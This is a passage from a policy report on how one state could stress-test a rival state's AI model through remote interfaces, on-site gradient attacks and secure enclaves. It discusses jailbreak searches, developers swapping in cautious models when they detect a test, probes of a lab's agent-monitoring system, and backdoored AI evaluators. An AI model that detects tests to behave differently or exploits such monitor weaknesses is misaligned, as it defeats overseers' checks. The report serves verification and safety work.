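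State B can reduce the access it has to grant by claiming less. If it promises only that its public service refuses harmful requests, it can reasonably decline a fine-tuning test. State A then has to decide whether that promise is worth having when it doesn't cover State B's own use of the model without filters.

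## Testing on the tested party's own machines: remote interface and on-site inspection

State B can grant much of this access through a remote interface or on-site testing while keeping its weights in its own buildings. AI developers already use versions of both with outside evaluators. In both cases, State B operates the computer that produces the evidence about its own claim.

### Remote testing

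A remote test needs little preparation. State B loads the model onto a server and gives State A a network address and login details. State A runs its attack program on its own machines. The program writes a probe and sends it to State B's server, which runs the model on the probe and returns the agreed signal. The program then uses that signal to write the next probe.

State A keeps its attack code, its judge model and any attacker model it has trained. State B sees every probe, the order in which they arrive, and the answers. Only the server's replies leave State B's building, usually text and sometimes token scores. Charnock and colleagues list ordinary security controls for such an interface, including accounts that close automatically, permissions limited to the task, and records of who connected and what they did.

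### On-site testing with gradients

In an on-site test, the attack code goes to the model. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a procedure developed by OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for studying private data and models without copying them. An outside researcher proposes a question and the code that would answer it. The owner approves the code, and the researcher receives only the result. Dailymotion, a French video platform, tried this in 2023 with researchers who wanted to know whether it recommended sexually suggestive videos more than others. It gave them mock data to write their code against, read the code, and let it run on the real records. The researchers learned that the platform did not recommend such videos disproportionately, without seeing the records themselves.

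The same procedure could supply gradients without releasing the weights:

1. State B gives State A a stand-in, such as an open model that responds to the same commands, so that State A can debug its attack program.
2. State A submits the program, and State B's engineers check it for anything that would copy the model.
3. State B runs the program on a machine that holds the weights and has no outside connection. State A's staff may watch.
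4. The program computes gradients in the machine's memory, uses them to choose token swaps, and discards them.
5. State B inspects the results, perhaps a list of suffixes and the model's answers to them, and releases them to State A.

The program needs only a few commands, such as one that returns the loss for a target opening and one that returns its gradient. State B can write these commands itself, so State A's engineers don't have to know how many layers the model has. A fine-tuning test would need only one more command, to train a temporary copy of the model.

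A limit on the size of the results would protect the weights even if State B misunderstood the code. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 holds at most 20 × log<sub>2</sub>(32,000) ≈ 299 bits, or about 37 bytes. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 billion bytes, so a program that secretly encoded the weights in its suffixes would have to send out about 370 million suffixes. State B would still have to read the code, because the limit doesn't protect small secrets such as the model's width, which fits into a single token.

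Sending the gradients themselves out of the building would be much riskier. Greedy Coordinate Gradient multiplies every candidate's embedding by the same gradient, so each list of values it produces is a combination of the *d* columns of the embedding table, where *d* is the width. State A could find the width from the rank of these lists, as it could with logits, and then recover the table up to an unknown linear transformation. Activations can reveal the width even more easily, because State A need only count the numbers in a full list. Charnock and colleagues warn that gradients and activations might help an evaluator reconstruct weights, which is a good reason to use them inside the building and export only the finished attack.

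The price for State A is that it has to show State B its methods.

| | Remote interface | On-site testing |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | State B | State B, perhaps with State A's staff watching |
| Where the attack code runs | On State A's machines | On State B's machines |
| What State B can see | Every probe and answer | Every probe and answer, and the attack code |
| Signals that can guide the attack | Text or scores, and deeper signals only if they cross the network | Any signal, including gradients |
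| What leaves the building | Every reply the server sends | The results that State B releases, and what the inspectors remember |

If State A uses a trained attacker model, it may have to load that model onto State B's machine too, and State B could copy it. State A would then face the same risk of theft that makes State B keep its weights on its own machines.

State A's staff could instead run the test under escort, much as arms-control inspectors work. Charnock and colleagues mention that other industries already use escorts, personnel screening, supervised reading rooms and bans on wireless connections. Human testers could adapt as they go more freely than approved code can.

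### Answering with a different model

State B could answer State A's probes with different weights, or with the same weights plus a hidden instruction to be careful. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that even a commercial developer has a motive to switch versions, because the one customers find most useful may not be the one that does best in a safety test.

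A selective switch requires State B to recognise the test. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in certain cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and weakened the emission controls at all other times. An AI developer does not need such elaborate detection, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and the system never leaves its control.

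Suppose State B recognises a share *r* of State A's probes and sends those to a cautious model. If an attack succeeds at rate *s* against the real model and at rate *c* against the cautious one, State A will measure

*m* = (1 − *r*)*s* + *rc*.

With *s* = 20%, *c* = 1% and *r* = 90%, the measured rate is 2.9%. On an interface built for the test, State B recognises every probe, so *r* is 100% and State A measures 1%.

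State A can reduce *r* by sending some probes through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the results. If an attack succeeds 20% of the time there and 1% of the time on the test interface, with the same filters running on both, State A has grounds to ask State B for an explanation. This works only until State B closes the accounts, and only for models the public can use, which excludes any that State B keeps for its own military or intelligence services.

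Inspectors on site can check that the machine has no network connection through which another model could answer, but they can't tell which weights are on it by looking. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving every version of a model an identifying code that reveals nothing about its design. That would help honest parties keep accurate records, but a dishonest State B could attach the right code to the wrong model. State A would need hardware that can prove which model ran. The next chapter covers this technique, called attestation.

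### Slowing the test

State B can also weaken a test without faking any answers. A remote server can respond slowly or fail often, and State A would struggle to distinguish obstruction from ordinary faults. On site, State B controls how many processors State A can use. By the rough estimate given earlier for a model with 400 billion weights, one gradient-optimised suffix takes about 150 processor-hours. Separate suffixes for 50 requests would take 7,500 processor-hours, which is a day and a half on 200 processors but 39 days on eight. If an agreement grants access to gradients for two weeks without specifying the number of processors, State B could supply too few for State A to do much testing.

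Reviewing the code also takes time. An adaptive attacker may want to change its program several times a day in response to what it finds, and State B could insist on reviewing each change. The two states could avoid these delays by approving in advance a program with settings that State A may change freely, though State B would find such a program harder to check.

### Recording the probes

State B can keep a copy of everything State A sends. The log of an adaptive attack is more useful to State B than a fixed list of questions because it records the whole search, including which changes State A kept and which attempts succeeded. State B could use the log to train its model against State A's method as well as the individual probes.

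If State A finds a serious flaw and State B repairs it, both may be safer. But a model trained against one attack method may resist only that method, and State A will then learn little from its next test about how the model would withstand other attackers. Worse, State B could repair each flaw overnight during the test, so that State A never attacks the same model for long. State A should therefore ask for a frozen copy and repeat some earlier successful probes at intervals. If they all stop working, State B has probably changed something.

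The probes may also contain secrets. A convincing weapons test uses questions and reference answers from State A's weapons experts, and State B learns from the questions what those experts consider important. Fine-tuning on a worked example would reveal even more.

### The case for protecting evaluators

Bucknall and colleagues argue that most work on outside testing has dealt with the developer's secrets and neglected the evaluator's. They define the problem with sets. Let *P<sub>B</sub>* be what State B wants to hide from State A, and *R<sub>A</sub>* what State A needs from State B for the test. *P<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>* are the same things with the roles reversed. The parties have a *mutual privacy problem* if neither overlap is empty:

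*P<sub>B</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>A</sub>* ≠ ∅ and *P<sub>A</sub>* ∩ *R<sub>B</sub>* ≠ ∅.

The first overlap might contain the model's internals, its training data and the design of its safeguards. The second arises less directly, because State B may not care about State A's questions but wants proof that State A is staying within the agreed test. The obvious way to get that proof is to watch everything State A does.

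Existing arrangements mostly settle this conflict in the developer's favour. Some companies promise certain customers not to record their queries, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, have therefore tested commercial models on a "semi-private" set and held back the fully private one. Casper and colleagues proposed ways to give auditors deep access, but in all of them the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can observe the audit. In OpenMined's procedure, the model's owner approves the evaluation code. Beers and Toner report that even in a trial with the UK AI Safety Institute that hid the test questions from Anthropic, the company could read the evaluation code.

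Cryptography doesn't yet solve the problem. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it, and researchers have proposed using such proofs in audits. Bucknall and colleagues say that those proposals assume the developer sees the whole audit, and that they know of no work that would let a server's operator prove it isn't keeping logs.

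One objection is that secrecy makes tests worse, because the developer knows the model best and could help. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic said its staff could have helped the auditors find more if the staff had known more about the auditors' method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can provide most of that help by giving the evaluator more access and information, even if the evaluator has to rediscover some things. This reply is more convincing for rival states than for companies, since State A could hardly rely on State B's advice about where to look.

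Bucknall and colleagues argue from incentives and give no example of an AI developer training on an evaluator's captured probes, but the incentives between rival states are strong enough that State A should plan for it. Training on captured probes would undermine adaptive testing less than a fixed question list, because State A can generate new probes for every visit. State A should keep its best methods for remote tests, where its code stays on its own machines, and take to State B's facility only methods it is willing to reveal. Gradient attacks are fairly well suited to on-site use, because researchers have already published many of the algorithms.

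### Access under the European code of practice

Developers' dealings with evaluators they partly trust are the best available evidence of what a tested party might grant. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three cumulative levels of access and match each to a standard that the code mentions.

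| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text, reasoning traces, versions from different stages of training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, an account of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| 2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks tokens, filter verdicts | The developer's own test methods in detail | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
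| 3 | All logits, activations and gradients, fine-tuning with any objective, the filters themselves | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Level 1 already goes well beyond the access an ordinary customer gets, but it has precedents. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates.

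Developers have also granted parts of level 2. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government testing institutes several versions of their safeguards, with details of known weaknesses and the filters' scores. Charnock and colleagues think that developers could offer all of level 2 now. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. The on-site gradient test described above is therefore technically plausible but had no public precedent at the leading companies. They worked from public documents, so developers may have allowed more in private.

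Practice has fallen furthest behind on testing time, as the week or less allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows. No developer appears to have given more than the 20 days. Longer tests can delay a developer's release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the evaluators end up testing an outdated version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer in a hurry could partly compensate by providing log-probabilities, which give firmer results from fewer samples. But neither more time nor deeper access can fully replace the other.

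European law can also compel access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 92 allows it to evaluate a model and to request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. Bucknall and colleagues note that the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A company that wants to sell in Europe has a strong reason to comply. State A has no such leverage over State B, whose position is closer to that of a developer in a voluntary evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues observe that such a developer can withdraw if it dislikes the evaluator's terms.

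### Which access worries developers most

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, examined the risks from the developer's side. For *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts, some from leading AI companies, and rated how much each type of access could contribute to theft, tampering and other harms. Google funded the work. The ratings rest on expert judgement, public incidents and earlier research, and they cover access by private evaluators, not government inspectors.

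Permission to change the model's internals, including by fine-tuning, was rated the most dangerous type of access. Sending queries was rated among the least dangerous, although a rival can train an imitation on a large number of answers. Permission to read the internals was rated a high theft risk, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them.

This ranking is awkward for State A because fine-tuning is the best-supported test for hidden knowledge. Part of the danger is that an intruder could plant a backdoor in a model that other people use, or remove its safeguards, but if State A fine-tunes only a temporary copy on an isolated machine, the model that State B deploys does not change.

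Hurel and colleagues describe a leak that occurred after a developer handed over weights instead. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without adequate restrictions, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Testing through an interface or on site would have prevented that kind of leak.

They recommend protections including machines from which nobody can export files, automatic expiry of logins, recorded sessions and reviews of query patterns. The recordings and reviews would help State B detect an attempt to steal the model, but they would also reveal State A's probes to State B. Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for outside access in May 2026 and call access decisions "ad hoc", so two rival states would have no settled practice to copy.

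### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly received a model for a short time before its release. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning traces.

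In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders working inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both companies then tried to control what the evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at another lab at the same time. Anthropic said this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

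Anthropic's terms became clearer on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. METR is in the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

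OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, using models, training data and monitoring records | Six people for four months, and OpenAI must confirm anything learned only from staff conversations before Apollo can publish it |
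| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages, they can talk only to certain people, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI presents them as the first phase and says that they meet its commitments under the White House accord on AI safety that it signed in September.

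The Goodfire agreement comes closest to weight access, since Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals with their own software. But it is a weak precedent for State A, because Goodfire is helping OpenAI improve its models rather than trying to prove OpenAI wrong. METR's position at Anthropic is a better precedent for independence. In May, METR (2026) published its view that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and five months later Anthropic gave METR wider access. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions for its reviews of that report.

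Access inside a company can also expose flaws quickly. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported in October that they found several new weaknesses.

These arrangements depend on a kind of trust that State B couldn't extend to State A. METR (2026) sorts what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, and it would lose its access, and probably much of its work, if it leaked any of this information. State A's engineers could agree to the same rules, but their government might order them to report everything they saw. The developers also choose their evaluators. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out, Anthropic is paying its first choice, Accenture's AI business Faculty, and already has a joint business group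 with Accenture. State B might well ask for a say in who inspects it, and State A would have good reason to refuse.

Anthropic did not give METR access to its model architecture. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms, including better architectures, halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If Anthropic won't show its architecture to a nonprofit it has invited in, State B is unlikely to show its own to a military rival. The on-site procedure described above can work without State B doing so.

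The closest example of a test between rivals took place in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported that each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the external safeguards relaxed, and published the results, including unfavourable ones. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5, wasn't yet available for the tests. The two companies compete hard, but they are subject to the same courts and either could have ended the exercise without losing much. Even so, they gave each other access only to models the public could already use.

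## Placing the weights in escrow: secure enclaves and jointly controlled data centres

When State B runs the test on its own machines, it can read State A's probes, and State A can't tell which model answered them. A *secure enclave* addresses both problems. It is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts everything it keeps in memory, so the machine's owner can't read the code or data inside. It can also issue an *attestation*, a signed statement of which code and model it ran. State B could then load its weights, and State A its probes, into the same machine without either side seeing the other's.

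### A sealed test, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out a procedure for a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other:

1. The auditor agrees the test program and the questions with a regulator.
2. The enclave starts from published software and creates two matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock data, but only the private key, which never leaves the enclave, can unlock it. A first attestation covers the software and the public key.
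3. The developer and the auditor each check that attestation. The developer then encrypts the model, the auditor encrypts the program and questions, and both send in their files.
4. The enclave decrypts the files and computes a *hash* of each, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit of the file changes.
5. The program questions the model inside a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither can tamper with the fingerprints.
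6. The program returns one aggregated result, such as the share of forbidden requests that the model answered.
7. The enclave signs a second attestation, which ties this result to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes it in a log.

State A would take the auditor's place and State B the developer's. In the original design, the developer sees neither the program nor the questions, and relies on the sandbox and the single result to protect its model. Rival states have no regulator above them, so State B would probably insist on checking the program before letting it run beside its weights.

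### What the signature proves

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that each chip derives its signing key from secret numbers the manufacturer builds into it, and that the manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys. A valid signature therefore shows that a genuine chip produced the attestation. The chip signs the hashes of the software it has loaded, and each side compares them with the hashes it expects. A hash doesn't show what the software does, so both sides also need the source code and a way of building it that always produces an identical file. State A's engineers can then build the software in their own country and check whether they get the same hash.

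The approved software also has to lock out its own administrators, because anyone who could log in after the chip had signed its attestation could change the code. *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) notes that in a common cloud set-up, administrators can enter a protected machine through the management software and read its contents. The system it describes releases decryption keys only to a program that has been checked separately. This check adds about 15 milliseconds to an attestation of 1.2 seconds.

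An attestation identifies the file that ran, but State B chooses the file. If State B loads an unusually cautious model, the chip will correctly sign that model's hash, so State A has to match the hash against the model that State B really uses. In the last stage of the procedure by Schnabl and colleagues, the public service runs in an enclave too, and users can get a signed statement that an answer came from the audited model. Scher and Thiergart also suggest checking that the tested weights are the same as those in deployment or training. Such checks would catch a swap on a public service only if State B ran that service in enclaves every day. State A couldn't ask for such a statement from a military system that it can't reach.

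Comparing hashes also lets State B take its weights home between tests instead of leaving them in escrow. When it loads them again, the hash will show whether they have changed. Long-term storage is useful mainly if State A fears that State B will delete the model or refuse to bring it back. In that case, the two states could store an encrypted copy and split the key. If *K* is the key and *R* is a random string of the same length, State A keeps *R* and State B keeps *K* ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ adds the two strings bit by bit without carrying. Each piece alone looks random, and together they give *K*. The split binds State B only if it has no complete copy of the key, so the enclave would have to create the key and hand out only the pieces.

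### The cost in speed

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The enclave had no graphics processor and little memory, so they compressed the model to 4 bits per weight. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of graphics-processor inference, but in its price table that ratio is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The table lists the enclave at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the graphics processor at $0.12, a ratio of about 48.

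If State A plans a search of 10,000 queries, 200 for each of 50 forbidden requests, and each reply is 200 tokens long, the model has to generate 2 million tokens. That takes 12.6 days at 1.84 tokens a second, or 2.75 hours at 202 tokens a second.

Nearly all of the delay came from running without a graphics processor. Even without the enclave, the compressed model produced only 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of cores. Compression also changed the model under test, lowering its score on a general knowledge exam from 58.9% to 51.4%. State B could fairly object to any verdict based on a damaged copy of its model, as could State A if the copy passed.

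Newer enclaves extend to the graphics processor, and three studies from 2026 measured how much they slow computation. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two open models on Google's cloud. Schambach and colleagues used an Nvidia processor later than the H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used up to eight processors from the still newer Blackwell generation. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in reporting small slowdowns, and they tested only speed and assumed the enclaves were secure.

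| Study | Processors | Loss of throughput in the enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15% and 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | 35% to 63% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

The first row restates the published gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, which Wang and colleagues calculated as shares of the enclave's lower speed. Even a 63% loss of speed would lengthen the 2.75-hour search to only about seven and a half hours, excluding the time State A's attacker and judge models need.

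Schambach and colleagues found that the loss was largest when the model handled one request at a time and smallest with big batches. An attacker who waits for each reply before writing the next probe would therefore face close to the largest loss. State A can avoid much of it by running many searches in parallel.

Large models can also now fit inside an enclave. A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up a terabyte. The B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested have 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, so a server with eight of them holds about 1.46 terabytes, which leaves room for an attacker model and a judge. Training on eight processors ran 10% to 13% slower in the enclave, so speed is no obstacle to a fine-tuning test, although fine-tuning every weight of a model that size takes far more memory than running it. Models that need several servers are harder to accommodate, and Trask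 and colleagues list linked clusters of enclaves as future work.

### Trials with Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenMined, the nonprofit behind the on-site procedure that Dailymotion tried, has taken part in both of the best-known trials between organisations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes one of them, held in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's own models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions. Each organisation wrote a mock version of its material so that a researcher could develop the code. Both then read and approved the code and sent the real files to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud.

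The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took 71 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

The second trial used material that both sides really wanted to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that outside evaluators had tested a proprietary Google DeepMind model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that studies AI auditing, used prompts from a reserve that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own secret prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation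 of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or replies.

Neither trial included an adaptive attack. The evaluators sent prepared questions, and no published account describes a prompt that depended on an earlier reply. The trials are good evidence that two organisations can run a test on one machine without revealing their secrets to each other, which would stop State B from rehearsing answers to a fixed list of questions. They don't show how well State A could search for a jailbreak under the same conditions.

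Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge gaps in the Gemini test. Google's software contained proprietary parts that the evaluators couldn't inspect, and removing them would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders couldn't rebuild every layer of the system and compare hashes. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, and both the model and the cloud were Google's. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that some of the code was closed, but State A could hardly do the same if State B were in Google's position.

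Replacing Google with an independent checking service would help, but users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the manufacturer and the machine's operator don't collude against them. The trials and speed tests above used chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, all American companies. In a test between the United States and China, China would have to believe that none of these companies would help Washington, whichever side's model was in the machine.

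Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makes of enclave, so that each party gets an attestation it trusts. They also note that every extra make is another place from which the secrets could leak. If State B's model ran once on American chips and once on Chinese ones, State A would have a result it could believe, but State B's weights would be only as safe as the weaker of the two enclaves.

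Governments are still interested in confidential evaluations. In March 2026 CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, signed a research agreement on them with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). (The centre has since become CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) NIST's announcement mentions national security as one reason for keeping models or test data secret, but doesn't mention tests between rival states.

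### Moving the attacker inside

In an adaptive attack, the program that writes the probes has to receive the replies. If that program runs outside the enclave, every reply has to leave the enclave. If only one aggregated result may leave, State A has to send in the entire attacker, including the search program, any attacker model it has trained, and the judge.

A working enclave prevents State B from copying State A's trained attacker model or logging its probes, both of which State B could do in an ordinary on-site test. State A can also fine-tune State B's model on a correct solution to a weapons problem without showing State B the solution, and the altered copy disappears when the enclave shuts down. These protections make several of the strongest tests described earlier easier to accept.

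State B has to approve code written to attack its model, but State A may not want to reveal that code. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its program, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying arrays of numbers. No function on the list can open a network connection. State A could then hide how it chooses its next probe, while State B could still confirm that the hidden code does only arithmetic.

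Arithmetic is enough to hide a message, though, so a program that can read the weights could still encode some of them in its results. State B can reduce this danger by giving the attack program only the model's text, so that the weights never reach it. If State A needs gradients or fine-tuning, however, State B has to rely on limiting the program's output.

Code review already causes delays on site, and it takes even longer here because any change to the program changes its hash, so both sides have to approve it again. At the pace of the 2024 trial, which concerned a much simpler program, ten changes in a day would take nearly five hours of joint meetings. State A could instead send in an AI agent that writes and revises attacks by itself, as the coding agents in *Claudini* did. State B would approve the sandbox, the list of permitted functions and the output limit once, and the agent could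 then change its methods within those limits without further approval. However, an agent that writes poor attacks would waste the visit, and State A's engineers couldn't look in to correct it.

### How much may leave

If State B's model has a trillion weights at 8 bits each, an output limit of one megabyte per test lets through at most a millionth of the model. State A would need a million tests, or about 19,000 years at one a week, to collect all of it. As in an on-site test, the limit doesn't protect small secrets. A megabyte holds as much text as a long novel, enough for a description of the model's architecture or the hidden instructions it runs under. State B should keep such secrets out of the enclave where it can, and set the limit as low as the test allows.

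How low that is depends on what State A needs to check. The figures below are for the search of 10,000 queries on 50 requests, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token carries at most 15 bits.

| What leaves the enclave | Most it can carry | What State A can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| The number of requests the model answered | 6 bits | Nothing beyond the figure itself |
| Which of the 50 requests it answered | 50 bits | Whether the failures concern weapons or something trivial |
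| A sample of 50 flagged replies | About 19 kilobytes | Whether the judge was right about them |
| All 10,000 replies | About 3.7 megabytes | Why the search failed or succeeded |

Schnabl and colleagues allow only a single result to leave the enclave. That would not be enough to support an accusation, because nobody outside could find the judge's mistakes. Releasing a random sample of flagged replies to a small panel from both states would fix much of this problem while revealing only about 19 kilobytes of data. The sample has to be random because the attack program could otherwise select replies and encode a message in their order.

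The program would also have to send out text that the *model* wrote. State B might have another reason to be uncomfortable with that, since the replies flagged in a successful test would be usable advice about weapons, and the panel would be handing them to a rival. The panel could instead read the replies on a screen inside the facility and leave with only its verdicts.

Human testers, who find attacks that automated search misses, need to see every reply. In the Gemini test, AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the replies, so the enclave released more than a single score. That was acceptable for a fixed list of prompts to a model that Google already sells. With human attackers, a continuous stream of text would leave the enclave, and State B couldn't monitor it for theft, as the operator of an ordinary remote service can, because State B can't read it.

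The stream poses little danger to the weights if the testers only chat with the model. All 10,000 replies could carry at most a few millionths of the model, and the testers couldn't run code to pack the weights into the text. They could still take away whatever their prompts get the model to reveal, along with examples for training an imitation. Schnabl and colleagues list this extraction through prompts as a gap in their design. The two states could narrow it by seating State A's testers at screens in a guarded room, with no phones or paper, while State B's guards watch the door and not the screens, though the testers could still remember a short secret.

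### An evaluator that both states build

Scher and Thiergart also mention using an AI system that both sides trust to carry out the evaluation. It would work inside the enclave, read every reply, follow up whatever looked promising and report only its conclusion. In principle, it could do a human tester's job without retaining what it had seen. They think this would be very useful for checking complex properties without revealing secrets, but they say it depends on favourable developments in AI.

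The two states would find it hard to trust the evaluator, because each would worry that the other had planted a backdoor in it during training. A certain phrase in the tested model's reply could then make the evaluator pass the model or put a secret into its report. The detection tools in *AuditBench* are still too unreliable to rule out such a backdoor.

A jointly built evaluator also has the same weakness as the fixed question list, because State B would have its own copy and could train its model against the evaluator for months. The two states could reduce this problem by building only the frame together. State A would then load its own secret goals, and perhaps further training for the evaluator, on the day of the test. State B would have to rely on the output limit to protect it from those additions, much as it would with State A's ordinary attack code.

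A plain program would be easier to agree on than an AI evaluator, because both sides can read its source code. It could contain the published attacks, the stopping rules and the format of the result, with blanks for State A's secret material. It would probably be weaker than State A's best attacker, but it would give both sides a minimum test whose result neither could blame on the other's software.

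### Who may house the machine

In 2025, researchers broke the protections of current enclaves with cheap equipment and physical access to the machine. Whoever houses the machine has physical access, so neither state can rely on encryption alone to protect its secrets from the host. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

If State A housed the machine, it might be able to extract State B's weights. If State B did, it might read State A's probes, or obtain a signing key and forge an attestation for a test that never took place. A third country hosting the machine would have all of these opportunities, and both states' intelligence services would have a reason to approach its staff.

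State A can recover from its loss by writing new probes and repeating a test it suspects was false, but State B can't get its weights back. So if one of the two has to be the host, it should be State B, where the weights are already. State A's inspectors would have to guard the machine from the delivery of the chips until the result was signed, because an hour alone with it might be enough for State B to undermine the attestation. As host, State B could also switch the enclave off, which Trask and colleagues describe as the host's one special power. The agreement should count an interrupted test as unfinished, or State B could switch the enclave off whenever it expected a bad result.

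The alternative is a data centre that neither side controls alone. Scher and Thiergart discuss a mutually trusted data centre, one that all parties believe is secure enough not to leak what runs there. They want it mainly so that the parties can rerun samples of each other's declared computing work. They call it "a tall order" and list it among the projects that have to start early, since most of the mechanisms they examined need years of research.

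*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using clusters of only a few machines, which both sides can physically secure. It says these clusters, and tamper-proof cases for the servers, still have to be developed. It is more critical of the security features inside today's chips. These could eventually leave the smallest margin for error, but for now they have severe problems, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust, and states may have to replace insecure chips altogether. The paper expects that a determined state could get round technical checks, on the chip or beside it, until research is much further along. But it offers at least a plausible answer to every obstacle it identifies, so it treats the delay as a matter of work still to be done.

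Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 they estimated that one version could go from design to testing in less than two years, and that engineers could fit it to existing chips. Such a case would address physical access, though each state would first want to confirm that the other couldn't open it unnoticed.

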